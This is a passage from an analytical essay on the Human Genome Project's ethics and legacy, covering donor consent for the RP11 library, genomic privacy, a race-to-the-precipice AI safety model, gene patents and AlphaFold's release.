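Celera's contract limited what scientists could do with the sequence. Other rules protected DNA donors and people whom genetic information might later harm. The public project's leaders wrote the main protections before Celera existed, so the race could affect only how well the leaders followed them. Stricter rules on access to genetic data came after the race, for largely unrelated reasons.

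| Date | What happened | |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The ELSI programme starts | Before the race |
| August 1996 | Donor rules call for several donors, all anonymous | Before |
| 1996 to 1997 | The ELSI programme loses its policy group | Before |
| October 1998 | An ethics board lets one donor supply most of the public sequence | During |
| May 2008 | The US bans genetic discrimination in health insurance and employment | After |
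| August 2008 | NIH takes pooled genetic data off its open web pages | After |

### The ELSI programme

At a press conference in 1988, a reporter asked Watson about ethics, and he promised part of the project's budget for studies of its effects on society. Juengst, who ran the NIH programme for these studies from 1990 to 1994, says in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (1996) that Watson decided this alone and surprised Congress. Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues, in *A conjunctural analysis of the origins of 'embedded ELSI'* (2024), doubt that the promise was so spontaneous. Earlier that year, Watson had been at a congressional hearing where a bioethicist called for such funding.

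NIH first set aside 3% of its genome budget for research on ethical, legal and social implications, and raised the share to 5% in 1991. The Department of Energy set aside 3% of its own genome budget after Senator Al Gore criticised it for reserving nothing. In 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum for NIH, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022). The yearly sum grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23.5 million in 2023, according to NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program*.

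The genome project's Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) programme paid for research on privacy, on the use of genetic information by insurers and employers, and on how doctors should introduce new tests. In 1989 scientists found the gene behind cystic fibrosis, and doctors began to debate whether to test the whole population for carriers. People would mainly use the results in decisions about having children, so the question touched on abortion. Other NIH institutes did not fund studies of such testing, and in 1991 the ELSI programme helped pay for them.

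Researchers in the genome project's ethics programme could not ask whether the project should go ahead at all. Juengst concedes this but thinks it may be proper, because people inside a project are poor judges of its priority. Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired the programme's working group, reported hearing Watson say that he had wanted "a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done". She had fallen out with the project's leaders by the time she published this, but it fits the view of other observers that Watson saw the ethics funding as money he had to spend for political reasons.

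The working group was the part of the programme that drafted policy. It had set up task forces on insurance and privacy, and in 1995 and 1996 it tried to address behavioural genetics, after the book *The Bell Curve* had claimed that there were racial differences in IQ. Collins vetoed a planned anthology on the subject, and Andrews resigned in February 1996. Collins said that the group needed some limits because it was not a free-standing commission. An outside review that he and Patrinos commissioned recommended that a committee under the US health secretary take over policy. The remaining members then resigned, and the group no longer existed by 1997.

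All this happened before Celera, so competition cannot explain it. A more likely reason is that the managers whose work the group examined also controlled its budget. Later researchers worked more closely with geneticists but on narrower questions. Karabin and colleagues cite a $30 million study of screening for hemochromatosis, an inherited disorder in which the body stores too much iron. The study began in 2000, and its ELSI researchers surveyed people who had taken the test but not those who might have refused it. Even so, their findings on cost and insurance contributed to advice against screening the general population.

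The race did not reduce the ethics programme's funding. Its 5% share of the budget was a legal minimum, so nobody could spend that money on sequencing machines. But by September 1998, when the project's leaders faced a hard question about a donor's consent, a panel that dealt with research grants had replaced the group that advised on such policy.

### A donor in Buffalo

The public project's donor rules grew out of a problem that researchers noticed in the summer of 1996. Almost all the DNA ready for sequencing came from four people, and at least two of them worked at the laboratories supplying it, according to the National Academies' *Privacy Issues in Biomedical and Clinical Research* (1998). Undark's *Haunting the Human Genome Project* (2024), an investigation based on more than a hundred documents in NHGRI's archive, adds that laboratories had made several of the existing clone libraries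 (complete sets of one person's DNA fragments, stored in bacteria) without any consent process. One library seems to have come from the body of a 19-year-old, which the family had donated to science but not specifically to the genome project.

Pieter de Jong, who made clone libraries at the Roswell Park Cancer Institute in Buffalo, New York, used his own blood for some of them in 1993 because he was in a hurry to apply for grants. This suggests that scientists cut corners on consent even without a rival like Celera.

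Collins and Patrinos issued new rules that August. The U.S. Department of Energy's *NCHGR-DOE Guidance on Human Subjects Issues in Large-Scale DNA Sequencing* required laboratories to get approval from an ethics board before making a DNA library, and advised them against recruiting their own staff, including the lead scientist. Researchers were not to know who the donors were, and donors were not to know whether their DNA had been used. The first human sequence would combine DNA from several people, because there would be little interest in who the donors were if each had supplied only a part. Donors had to be told that they could not withdraw later, since copies of the data would already have spread.

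De Jong advertised for volunteers in the *Buffalo News* in March 1997, and ten men and ten women gave blood. A counsellor numbered the samples without recording whose they were, and de Jong picked one man's sample and one woman's at random. According to the consent form, the researchers expected "no more than 10%" of the final sequence to come from any one donor. De Jong believed the project would use ten new libraries.

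The man's library, RP11, was ready that August and was very good. By September 1998 the project's leaders were planning to take 60 to 90% of the sequence from it. Collins wrote to colleagues that the wording of the form made him uneasy. He noted that the word "expect" did not strictly forbid using more, but asked, "how far can we push this?" In October he joined a conference call with the chair of Roswell Park's ethics board. According to another participant's notes, he said that keeping to 10% would devastate the project's momentum. Collins accepts that it was unusual for a funder to take part in such a call, but denies pressuring the board.

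On 27 October the board voted unanimously against asking the ten men for new consent. It reasoned that the form had stated an expectation, not a guarantee, that the project had used several donors as promised, and that each donor's share would change as others were added. The men had also agreed to let the laboratory grow their cells indefinitely, which the board took as consent to almost anything. The board thought that a larger share added little risk, that tracking down the men could reveal who they were, and that delaying the genome would be unethical because patients stood to benefit from it.

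RP11 supplied 74% of the draft that the public project published in 2001. His DNA still makes up more than 70% of the most widely used reference genomes, the standard sequences that laboratories compare new ones against, though he probably does not know it.

In *Ethics choices during the Human Genome Project reflected their policy world*, LoTempio, Donohue and colleagues (2025) defend the board. They think it was right to put anonymity first, because the law then gave people little protection against genetic discrimination, and conclude that the donors were not misled. One of them, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno, had told Undark a year earlier that the volunteers should have been asked again. Paul Appelbaum, a specialist in medical law and ethics at Columbia University, told Undark that a reasonable person would have taken the form to mean that the researchers intended to use no more than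 10%.

The board makes a strong point about risk, since anybody with a sample of the man's DNA could match it to 7% of the sequence as easily as to 70%. But the 1996 rules had limited each donor's share for another reason, to make people less curious about who the donors were. LoTempio and colleagues admit that the board said nothing about this, and Appelbaum's reading of the form is better.

The board considered only whether to contact the men. The project could also have kept its promise by making more libraries, which would have taken time.

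### Was the race to blame?

Collins and Eric Green, who later directed NHGRI, told Undark that the reasons were mainly technical. People's genomes differ in structure, so a sequence stitched together from ten people would contain more errors. Collins said that Celera was "not the driving factor at all" in the decision to move fast.

Others who were there disagree. Waterston thought the technical problem was minor, and recalled that no second library was ready when Celera forced the project to speed up. Two colleagues who had prepared the libraries with him also remember a shortage of libraries as the main reason. De Jong believes the leaders "didn't want to lose the race". Patrinos, who had written the 1996 rules with Collins, said they were panicking and the ethical issues "were not front and center".

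Waterston's account fits the public project's method better. Each clone came from one person and the centres assembled it separately, so differences between people would cause trouble mainly where neighbouring clones joined. His account also fits the records from 1998. That October, the other laboratory making new libraries, at the California Institute of Technology, had the material for a second one but heard that there was no longer much interest. The public side had just adopted its draft-first plan. With a deadline of 2005, it could probably have waited for more libraries.

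The project described its donors inaccurately in 2001, and haste does not explain this, because an accurate description would have taken a few sentences. In its *Nature* paper, the project named eight libraries and said they came from anonymous donors chosen by a kind of lottery. Six of the eight were the older libraries that had caused the alarm in 1996. Four of those six, which supplied more than 9% of the draft, came from de Jong's own blood. The 1996 rules allowed laboratories to use old libraries for small parts of the sequence if they obtained proper consent and approval, but Collins told Undark he did not know whether anyone had gone back to the 19-year-old's family.

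### Celera's donors

Celera also presented its donors as anonymous. In the DNA Learning Center's *DNA donors for sequencing at Celera, Craig Venter*, Venter says that the company chose three women and two men of different ethnic backgrounds, and used more DNA from one donor so that variation between people would not confuse the assembly. Collins and Green gave the same technical reason, but it mattered more for Celera, whose software assembled all the donors' DNA at once.

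In 2002 Venter disclosed that he was the main donor. "How could one not want to know about one's own genome?" he asked, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Venter claims human genome is his own*. Some of Celera's scientists were dismayed and said he had subverted agreements about anonymity.

Venter had certainly consented to the use of his DNA. The 1996 rules advised against using a lead scientist's DNA because staff might feel pressed to volunteer, their identity would be hard to protect, and the choice would look elitist. The rules applied to publicly funded laboratories, so Celera did not have to follow them. Only the third concern really applies to the head of a company, and Venter chose to give up his anonymity. He later published his whole genome under his own name, and *The Diploid Genome Sequence of an Individual Human* (2007) records his full consent.

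Each side announced a genome from several anonymous people but published one that came mostly from a single man. This was more serious on the public side, because its donor had received a form saying he would not be the main source and had no say in the change.

### Open data becomes controlled data

The reference genome stayed in the public domain, but the rules tightened for data gathered after 2003 from large numbers of patients whose diseases were on record. At first, NIH required researchers to apply for individual patients' data but published the pooled results openly, such as the share of patients with a certain disease who had a particular DNA variant. Most scientists assumed that nobody could identify one person from an average over hundreds or thousands.

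In 2008 Nils Homer, David Craig and colleagues showed that this was wrong. Suppose someone has a sample of a man's DNA and wants to know whether he was in a study. For each variable site in the genome, they calculated

D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

where *Y* is the frequency of a variant in the man himself (0, 0.5 or 1), *P* its frequency in the general population and *M* its frequency in the study group. A positive D means that he resembles the study group more than the population.

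A single site gives almost no evidence of whether the man is in the group. If *P* is 0.3 and he carries two copies of the variant, adding him to a group of 500 with a frequency of 0.3 raises *M* to 0.3014, so *D* is 0.0014. Chance differences between groups of that size are about ten times larger. But chance pushes *D* up at some sites and down at others, while his presence always pushes it slightly up. Averaged over hundreds of thousands of sites, his effect becomes detectable. Anyone who learned in this way that he was in the patient group would also learn that he had the disease.

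NIH responded within weeks by moving the pooled results into its controlled-access database. To get data from it, a scientist must describe a specific project and have their institution sign the request, which an NIH committee then approves or rejects. In 2018 NIH reopened most pooled results after concluding that the risk was small for most studies.

Open data from individuals also turned out to be less anonymous than donors had been told. In 2013 Melissa Gymrek, Yaniv Erlich and colleagues identified about 50 people in the 1000 Genomes Project, an open collection of anonymous genomes. They read markers on the men's Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son as surnames usually do, and looked for matching families on genealogy websites. Bioethics Today's *Whose DNA is it anyway?* argued that researchers could no longer offer anonymity and should recontact their subjects about the changed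 risk. The 1996 rules had assumed that nobody could link a sequence to a donor without a fresh sample of the donor's DNA, but after 2013 a distant relative's DNA might be enough.

The US also reduced the harm that being identified could cause. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act became law in May 2008, eleven years after the Buffalo volunteers gave blood. It bars health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people, but does not cover life or disability insurance. Dolan and colleagues list the law as an outcome of ELSI research, while NHGRI says only that the research "contributed momentum".

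NIH and Congress adopted these measures because scientists had found new risks or because campaigners had pressed for years. Commercial competition played little part.

### Managed access for hazardous biology

Privacy controls protect the people whose data is in a database. Biosecurity experts now want similar controls to protect the public, because some AI tools trained on biological data could help someone design a more dangerous virus. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, cites the controls on human genome data as a precedent. It proposes four risk levels and distinguishes downloading a tool from using it on its developer's computers.

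| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an interface |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Such users, with a reason to need it | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation |
| 4, high | Such users, with a specific project that requires it | Such users, with a reason to need it |

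Level 1 includes a model that predicts whether two proteins will bind. Level 4 includes a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked against new laboratory data on what different variants do. An institutional email address might be enough to get access at level 2, while at level 4 the developer would check grant documents or call a colleague of the applicant.

The interface matters because it lets the developer watch for unusual use and keep the safeguards in place. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards and pass the model on, and the developer cannot get it back. The 1996 donor rules included the same warning about published DNA.

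Data need protection too, because anyone with a model's code, its training data and enough computing power can rebuild it, even if the developer withholds the weights. Carter and Butchello would give a higher risk level to tools trained on new laboratory data about pathogens, because such data are scarce. They also report that Microsoft's researchers tested whether AI-altered sequences could get past the screening that companies making DNA to order use to detect requests for dangerous sequences. The tools and data from that test would have helped anyone trying to evade the screening, so Microsoft and a biosecurity organisation restricted them through tiered access.

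The framework has two weak points. First, its example for level 2 is a general model trained on a wide range of protein or DNA sequences that nobody has tested in the laboratory. A user who downloads the model can train it further on pathogen data, so its risk may not stay low. Second, several experts consulted for the report pointed out that the checks favour scientists at well-known universities over those in poorer countries. They urged flexible criteria and human reviewers, which many academic developers cannot afford.

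The framework is voluntary, so a developer that checks every user could lose users to one that does not. This raises the broader question of how competition affects developers' caution.

### A model of racing and safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability of avoiding a disaster equals the winner's safety level, whatever precautions the other teams took. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

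Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing less than s − Δ. Winning would then be worth almost s − Δ to the follower, against s(1 − e) for letting the leader win. The follower holds back as long as the second figure is at least as large, which means as long as

s ≤ Δ/e

So the leader sets its safety level s to Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1 (full safety). With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Its expected payoff would then be almost 0.5, compared with 0.4 if it lost.

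| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

A closer race and more hostile rivals therefore both raise the risk, and so can information about the teams' capabilities. At an enmity of 0.5, if neither team knew its own capability or the other's, only that both lay between 0 and 1, both would choose full safety. Four such teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5.

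The genome race resembled the model in some ways. The public side's leaders strongly wanted to avoid losing because they feared that a company would control the genome. They also thought the race was close. In September 1998 Lander believed that Venter would have a draft before the following summer, although Celera did not start on human DNA until September 1999. The teams in the model know the true gap, but Lander guessed wrong. The rule requiring many donors, which took time to follow, was not kept, while rules that took little time, such as two-way confidentiality and the ELSI budget, survived.

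Other assumptions of the model fit the genome race badly. In the model a disaster hurts the team that causes it, so every team has some reason to be careful. The risk from using RP11's DNA fell on RP11, so the project's leaders had less to lose by cutting this precaution than the model supposes. The model also assumes that only the winner's standards count, but the genome race had no single winner because both sides published. Finally, the model has no regulator, while the public project needed an ethics board's approval. The board approved the change partly because it accepted that delay would harm patients, and an outside check does little to slow a race when the checker believes this.

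The race therefore probably weakened one protection, the limit on each donor's share, and there is no sign that it weakened the others. The lapses over consent and the end of the ELSI working group came before Celera, so the genome project would have had these problems even without a rival.

This judgement rests on one decision and on what people remembered 25 years later. Nobody has shown that RP11 came to any harm, and the experts whom Undark consulted thought harm unlikely. The evidence on Celera is weaker still, because most of it is what Venter chose to say about his own company. The case is also weak evidence of how a team behaves when its own mistake could cause a catastrophe. The model assumes that risk, and some developers of general AI models fear it when they test their models for safety.

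## Who received the benefits

The donor rules protected the few people who gave DNA for the sequence. The public project's leaders expected everyone else to benefit from the sequence, and since 2003 anyone has been able to download it for free. But it was most useful to people who had a laboratory to use it in, or a health system that would pay for the resulting tests and drugs.

### The $796 billion estimate

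The best-known estimate of the gains comes from a 2011 study by Battelle, a research institute in Ohio. It put federal spending on the project at $3.8 billion, or $5.6 billion in 2010 prices, and the resulting US economic output up to 2010 at $796 billion, or $141 for every dollar spent. The charitable foundation of Life Technologies, which sold laboratory equipment, paid for the study.

Battelle used an input-output model, which is built on a table of what each of more than 420 American industries buys from the others. When a sequencing centre spends a dollar, its suppliers spend part of it on their own supplies, and the staff of both spend their wages. In a simplified version with one industry, let *k* be the part of each dollar that people spend again within the country. A dollar then leads to total sales of

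1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

Battelle's multiplier for the project's budget was 2.98, which corresponds to a *k* of about 0.66. The full model does this for every industry at once. If *d* lists the original spending by industry, and *A* gives what each industry buys from the others per dollar of its own sales, total output *x* satisfies

x = d + Ax, so x = (I − A)^(−1) d

where *I* is the identity matrix. Battelle added up three kinds of spending.

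| Billions of 2010 dollars | Direct | With the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| The Human Genome Project, 1988 to 2003 | 5.6 | 16.8 |
| Later federal genome research, 2004 to 2010 | 7.2 | 21.5 |
| The genomics industry, 1993 to 2010 | 252.0 | 757.9 |
| Total | 264.8 | 796.3 |

Only 2% of the total, or $16.8 billion, came from the project's own budget. Battelle modelled that budget as ordinary spending on scientific research, so a $5.6 billion programme on any other subject would have produced the same figure. The genomics industry accounts for 95% of the total. Battelle included all the jobs at firms whose main business was genomics, and a share of drug companies' research that it assumed had grown from 3% to 20% by 2010.

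The ratio of 141 to 1 compares the output of an entire industry, and of the later federal research, with the cost of the Human Genome Project alone. Dividing by all the federal money gives 62 to 1. Battelle's update two years later put the impact at $965 billion from $14.5 billion of federal research, according to United for Medical Research (2013), a coalition of research organisations. That is 67 to 1, but the calculation still counts the whole industry as a result of federal research.

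Battelle bases its claim that the project created the industry on interviews with leading figures in the field, one of whom said that without it "the industry would not exist". The project surely made the industry bigger, but by Battelle's count 15,254 people already worked in it in 1993, nearly two thirds of them for instrument makers. Battelle also names Celera, Human Genome Sciences and Incyte among the companies that marked the industry's beginning, so it seems to credit the public project with its competitors' business. A better estimate would include only what the project added or made happen sooner, which is much harder to work out.

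Economists had other objections, as Drake reported in *What is the Human Genome Worth?* Bruce Weinberg of Ohio State University said that Battelle had counted the salaries of the people who sequenced the genome as a benefit, when they were a cost of the project. The government could also have spent the money on something else or left it with taxpayers. Martin Grueber, who co-wrote the study, said that his team had not tried to account for those alternatives. Weinberg was sure the project was valuable but doubted that this method measured its value.

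Battelle's estimate is more useful as a rough guide to which businesses were using the results. Drug companies' genomics research came to $9.1 billion in 2010, about two fifths of the industry's direct output, and specialised genomics firms produced the rest. The $9.1 billion figure depends on the assumed 20% share, and the estimate covers only the US.

Patients had gained less by then. Battelle conceded that the main effects might not yet have reached daily medical practice, except in some cancers. In 2011 Eric Lander counted about 2,850 genes behind rare inherited diseases, roughly twice the number of disease genes known in 2003. For the families concerned, this mostly meant an accurate diagnosis, and treatments came more slowly. Battelle lists Herceptin and Gleevec among the cancer drugs based on genomics, but American regulators approved Herceptin in 1998 and Gleevec in May 2001, so their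 makers developed both without the finished sequence.

### Myriad's monopoly on a cancer test

Some variants of two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2, greatly increase a woman's risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Myriad Genetics, a company in Salt Lake City, applied for patents on BRCA1 in 1994, two years before the Bermuda meeting. Its patents covered the genes' DNA and methods of looking for variants in them. Myriad sent its competitors warning letters and fought two lawsuits, which the parties settled. *After Myriad* (Cook-Deegan and Niehaus, 2014) reports that nine laboratories that had been offering a BRCA test withdrew from the American market. Myriad was then the only company selling the test in the US, and by the end of 2013 it had performed more than a million tests and earned over $2.8 billion from them.

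According to *Sorry you asked?* (Cook-Deegan, Geary and colleagues, 2024), the price rose from $2,400 to about $4,100. About $700 of the increase paid for an extra test, added in 2006, that detects large rearrangements of the genes. The rest is hard to explain by costs, because the cost of sequencing an entire human genome fell from about $12 million in 2006 to $1,200 in 2015. Economists have found that gene patents had little effect on later research on average, but they looked at whether a test for a gene existed, not what patients paid for it.

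In May 2009 the American Civil Liberties Union sued on behalf of 20 plaintiffs, including women who wanted BRCA tests and laboratory directors who wanted to offer them. A federal judge invalidated all fifteen disputed patent claims, and an appeals court then restored those on DNA molecules. On 13 June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that nobody can patent a natural stretch of DNA merely by isolating it. Complementary DNA, which laboratories make by copying RNA, remained patentable, but most genetic tests do not need it. By noon on the day of the ruling, two companies were offering BRCA tests.

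Myriad sued them and several others, relying on patent claims that the Supreme Court had not considered. One competitor gave up, but in March 2014 a judge refused to order another to stop selling while its case continued. By February 2015 all the cases had been dismissed or settled. Cook-Deegan and Niehaus collected the list prices in 2014 for a full analysis of both genes.

| Laboratory | Price in 2014 |
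|---|---|
| Myriad | $4,040 |
| LabCorp | $2,895 |
| Quest | $2,495 |
| Ambry, GeneDx, University of Washington | $2,200 |
| Invitae | $1,500 |
| Counsyl | $999 |

Competitors entered within hours, so the patents had clearly been keeping them out. It is less clear how much the ruling lowered prices, because sequencing costs were already falling and Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, changed how it paid for genetic tests in 2013. Myriad's ten broadest patents would have expired by the end of 2015 anyway, so the ruling probably brought competition forward by two or three years.

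Cook-Deegan and colleagues think the most important result was that laboratories could add the two genes to panels, which test many genes at once. By May 2022, 43 companies were selling panels for inherited breast and related cancers. A panel could infringe a patent on any gene it includes. The team found 3,317 American patents whose claims named at least one of 27 genes that the main cancer-testing laboratories all tested.

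Supporters of gene patents reply that investors need them. Sasha Hoyt, whose study Cook-Deegan and colleagues discuss, estimated that venture capital investment in diagnostics was nearly $9.3 billion lower in the four years after a related Supreme Court ruling in 2012 than it would otherwise have been. Cook-Deegan and colleagues respond that she did not account for other changes in those years, and that the number of genetic tests on the market rose from about 74,000 in 2018 to 175,000. In July 2026 a Senate committee considered a bill that would let companies patent human genes again, according to *A Bill to Patent Human Genes* (2026), a summary by the campaign group I-MAK. Few human genes are left to discover, so new patents would mostly cover variants and testing methods.

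### Private databases

Myriad's monopoly also gave it data. Nearly every American BRCA sample went to its laboratory, so it saw rare variants that nobody else had seen often enough to interpret. In 2004 it stopped sharing most of them with public databases, and doctors who used its online system had to agree not to share the data without permission. According to *Our Shared Code*, Myriad claimed in 2013 that it failed to interpret a variant in only 3% of its tests, while most European laboratories failed in about 20%. A patient with an unclear result does not know whether to consider preventive surgery. Robert Cook-Deegan pointed out at the time that trade secrets, unlike patents, do not expire.

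The 2013 ruling did not affect Myriad's database. Scientific American's *Myriad Genetics Embroiled in Breast-Cancer Data Fight—Again* reported that the company had still not shared it, despite requests from researchers. Some patients filed a complaint, hoping to establish that testing companies have a legal duty to give people their full results.

Myriad's rivals had a strong incentive to catch up, but none had enough data to do it alone, so most put their variants into public databases. One of these, BRCA Exchange, listed 11,923 variants in October 2016, fewer than Myriad had, and 72,467 by March 2024. *Patenting and Licensing in Genomics* (Park, Cook-Deegan and Rai) describes how Myriad announced, on the tenth anniversary of the ruling, that it would share its variants and that it now opposed patents on natural DNA sequences. ClinVar, a US government database, now lists 15,099 entries from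 the company. Myriad had kept its variants private for 19 years, about eight years longer than its main patents would have lasted. Like Celera, it released its data once competitors had made them less valuable.

The consumer genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, raising the question of what happens to research data when the firm holding them fails. Nearly a quarter of Americans have taken a consumer genetic test, according to *When genomics companies act as biobanks*, and 23andMe's customers could choose to let scientists use their data. Most public concern was about privacy, but LoTempio and colleagues, in *Impact of the 23andMe bankruptcy on preserving the public benefit of scientific data*, also worry that a company can close off data of great value to medicine. They argue that customers contributed because they expected a public benefit, so the law should require every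 later owner to preserve that benefit.

This proposal addresses a weakness of privately held data. If a company goes bankrupt, its database can be sold to a buyer who never made the original promise. The public project's sequence did not have this problem because databases in the US, Europe and Japan held the same copy. But 23andMe could not have solved it by publishing all its data, because outsiders could then have identified its customers. Such data need an owner who acts for the people who supplied them. Sturdy gives the example of PXE International, run by families with a rare genetic disorder, which manages the patents and other rights from research on its members' tissue and data.

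### Did open data mainly help large drug companies?

Sturdy thinks that putting data in the public domain is not enough to distribute its benefits fairly. When nobody owns a resource, nobody can set conditions on its use, and the people with the most money and technical skill get the most out of it. The legal scholars Anupam Chander and Madhavi Sunder, whom he quotes, call the belief that everyone will exploit an open resource equally "the romance of the commons".

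Sturdy's main evidence is that big drug companies helped to pay for open data because it suited them, and he adds that the law then changed in their favour. In 2001 the US patent office tightened its rules so that gene fragments of unknown function no longer qualified for patents, and an appeals court upheld the change in 2005. Small biotechnology firms lost the patents they had hoped to license, while drug companies could still patent the drugs they developed from the same sequences. Patients had little say in any of this. Sturdy found that ten of the fifteen medical data-sharing projects described in a recent book consisted entirely or largely of researchers, and that patient organisations had a leading role in only two.

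The reply to Sturdy is that open data also made it cheap for small firms to enter the business. Large drug companies could easily afford Celera's subscription and new ones could not, so free data helped the new ones more. *The emergence of commercial genomics* (Wiechers, Perin and Cook-Deegan, 2013) found that the young genomics industry relied heavily on publicly available science and public funding. The BRCA test is better evidence because it shows new sellers entering the market. Once the patents were gone, any laboratory could sell a test, and shared variant data made up for much of Myriad's head start in interpreting the results.

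Both arguments fit the evidence because they apply to different products. Free data lowers the cost of the first step, and what happens next depends on the cost of the others. Laboratories could launch most genetic tests in the US without approval from the Food and Drug Administration, so dozens of companies entered the market. A new drug needs years of clinical trials, so small firms that started work on one with the same free sequence usually needed a large company's money to finish. Much of the profit then went to the large company.

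### People whom the data fit less well

Newer sequencing machines produce much shorter reads than 1990s machines did, so laboratories usually match each of a patient's reads to the reference genome and look for differences, rather than assemble the patient's genome from scratch. If a patient has a stretch of DNA that the reference lacks, reads from that stretch match nothing or match the wrong place, and the laboratory may miss it. More than 70% of the standard reference comes from one man in Buffalo, and no single person carries all the common human variants.

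The studies that link variants to disease have a bigger gap, because most of their volunteers have had European ancestry. Doctors can estimate someone's risk of a common disease with a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many variants:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here *x* is the number of copies of a variant that the person carries (0, 1 or 2) and β is the variant's effect, which researchers estimate from their volunteers. Many variants in a score do nothing themselves but tend to be inherited with one that has an effect. How often the two are inherited together differs between populations, so a score developed in Europeans predicts less well in people of other ancestries.

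*Conceptualizing the public good for genomics in the global South* (2025) is a published discussion among geneticists and social scientists, several of them from Latin America. Ricardo di Lazzaro Filho, who works for a commercial genetics company in Brazil, says that the company's score for type 2 diabetes works better in customers with more European ancestry. The company sells the score anyway but finds its accuracy hard to define, because most Brazilians have mixed ancestry. Iscia Lopes-Cendes contributed data on Brazilian patients of mixed ancestry to a large international study, which left those patients out of its analysis because they did not fit its population categories.

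Adding more people to the databases helps only if they also share in the results. Di Lazzaro Filho's company now sells an ancestry test for about $60, less than a third of its price ten years earlier, so cheaper technology has reached some Brazilians. But Ernesto Schwartz-Marin describes a scientist in Ecuador who sent samples to a German laboratory and was still waiting for the results three years later, although the Germans had already published papers based on them. Mexico passed a law on "genomic sovereignty" to stop such one-sided exchanges. Schwartz-Marin opposes sovereignty because he thinks it makes room for authoritarian rule and puts elites in charge of the data. He also doubts that including more people in the research is enough when only those who can pay will get the resulting healthcare.

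The Human Pangenome Reference Consortium, based in the US, is trying to correct the reference genome. A pangenome combines the genomes of many people, so that software can match a fragment of sequenced DNA to whichever version fits best. The consortium is supposed to release everything without restriction, after each donor consents once. Alice Popejoy, who works on its ethics team, objects that the main users will be specialists with powerful computers, while the donors bear the privacy risks. She would ask donors to help decide how others may use their data. That might slow some research, but it would give donors a say over uses nobody has thought of yet.

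A better reference would still improve diagnosis for people whom the present one fits badly, but her objection shows that free access and fair distribution are different things. The BRCA test is the clearest evidence. Myriad had to publish the genes' sequences to get its patents, so anyone could read them, but an American woman without insurance still faced a bill of about $4,000 for the test. In Europe, natural gene sequences are still patentable, but some governments there gave themselves the power to force patent holders to license diagnostic tests, and Myriad never established a monopoly in any country outside the US. Popejoy regards Genomics England, which she advised when it began sequencing for the National Health Service, as a public good because patients can use its services whether or not they can pay.

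## Protein-structure AI: one developer that opened a model and then restricted the next

By 2003 the genome had given scientists the make-up of nearly every human protein, but not the proteins' shapes. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and each group of three DNA bases codes for one of them. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Working out one shape in the laboratory takes months to years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Laboratories have worked out the shapes of about 130,000 different proteins since the 1970s, while databases hold the sequences of hundreds of millions.

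DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built a series of models called AlphaFold that predict a protein's shape from its sequence. It released AlphaFold 2 openly in 2021. In 2024 it published a paper on AlphaFold 3, a closely related model with much the same users, but let outsiders use the model only through a limited website.

### A model trained on a public archive

Both models learned mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that dates from 1972. Since the 1990s, structural biologists have had to deposit their results there to publish. The rule resembles the Bermuda Principles, but the data may be released later, because a laboratory can keep a deposited structure confidential for up to a year. DeepMind used the archive for free, as Celera had used the public genome sequence.

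AlphaFold 2 also compares each protein with related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often comes with a change in the other, so positions that vary together are probably close together. The model uses many of these clues to narrow down the protein's possible shapes.

Researchers test these predictions in a contest held every two years since 1994, using proteins whose structures laboratories have solved but not yet released. The main score is

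score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4

where *P₁* is the percentage of amino acids that the model places within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true position, *P₂* the percentage within 2, and so on. Until 2016 the winning teams rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018 and AlphaFold 2 nearly 90 in 2020, about the level that the judges treated as equal to an experiment.

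### AlphaFold 2 in the open

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described the method in July 2021, and DeepMind released the code and model weights at the same time. Predictions for nearly all human proteins followed a week later. Decades of experiments had covered 17% of the amino acids in those proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021). DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory put the predictions in a free database, which grew from 365,000 structures to more than 200 million in a year.

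They left viral proteins out of the database for safety reasons. This was a weak precaution because the weights were public, so anyone with the computing skills could run the model on a viral protein.

Outsiders soon found that simple changes to the input made AlphaFold 2 surprisingly good at predicting how two proteins fit together, a task DeepMind had not built it for. DeepMind then trained a version specially for that task. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), DeepMind's staff describe these events, and so acknowledge that the company gained from outsiders' experiments.

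### What free predictions did for research

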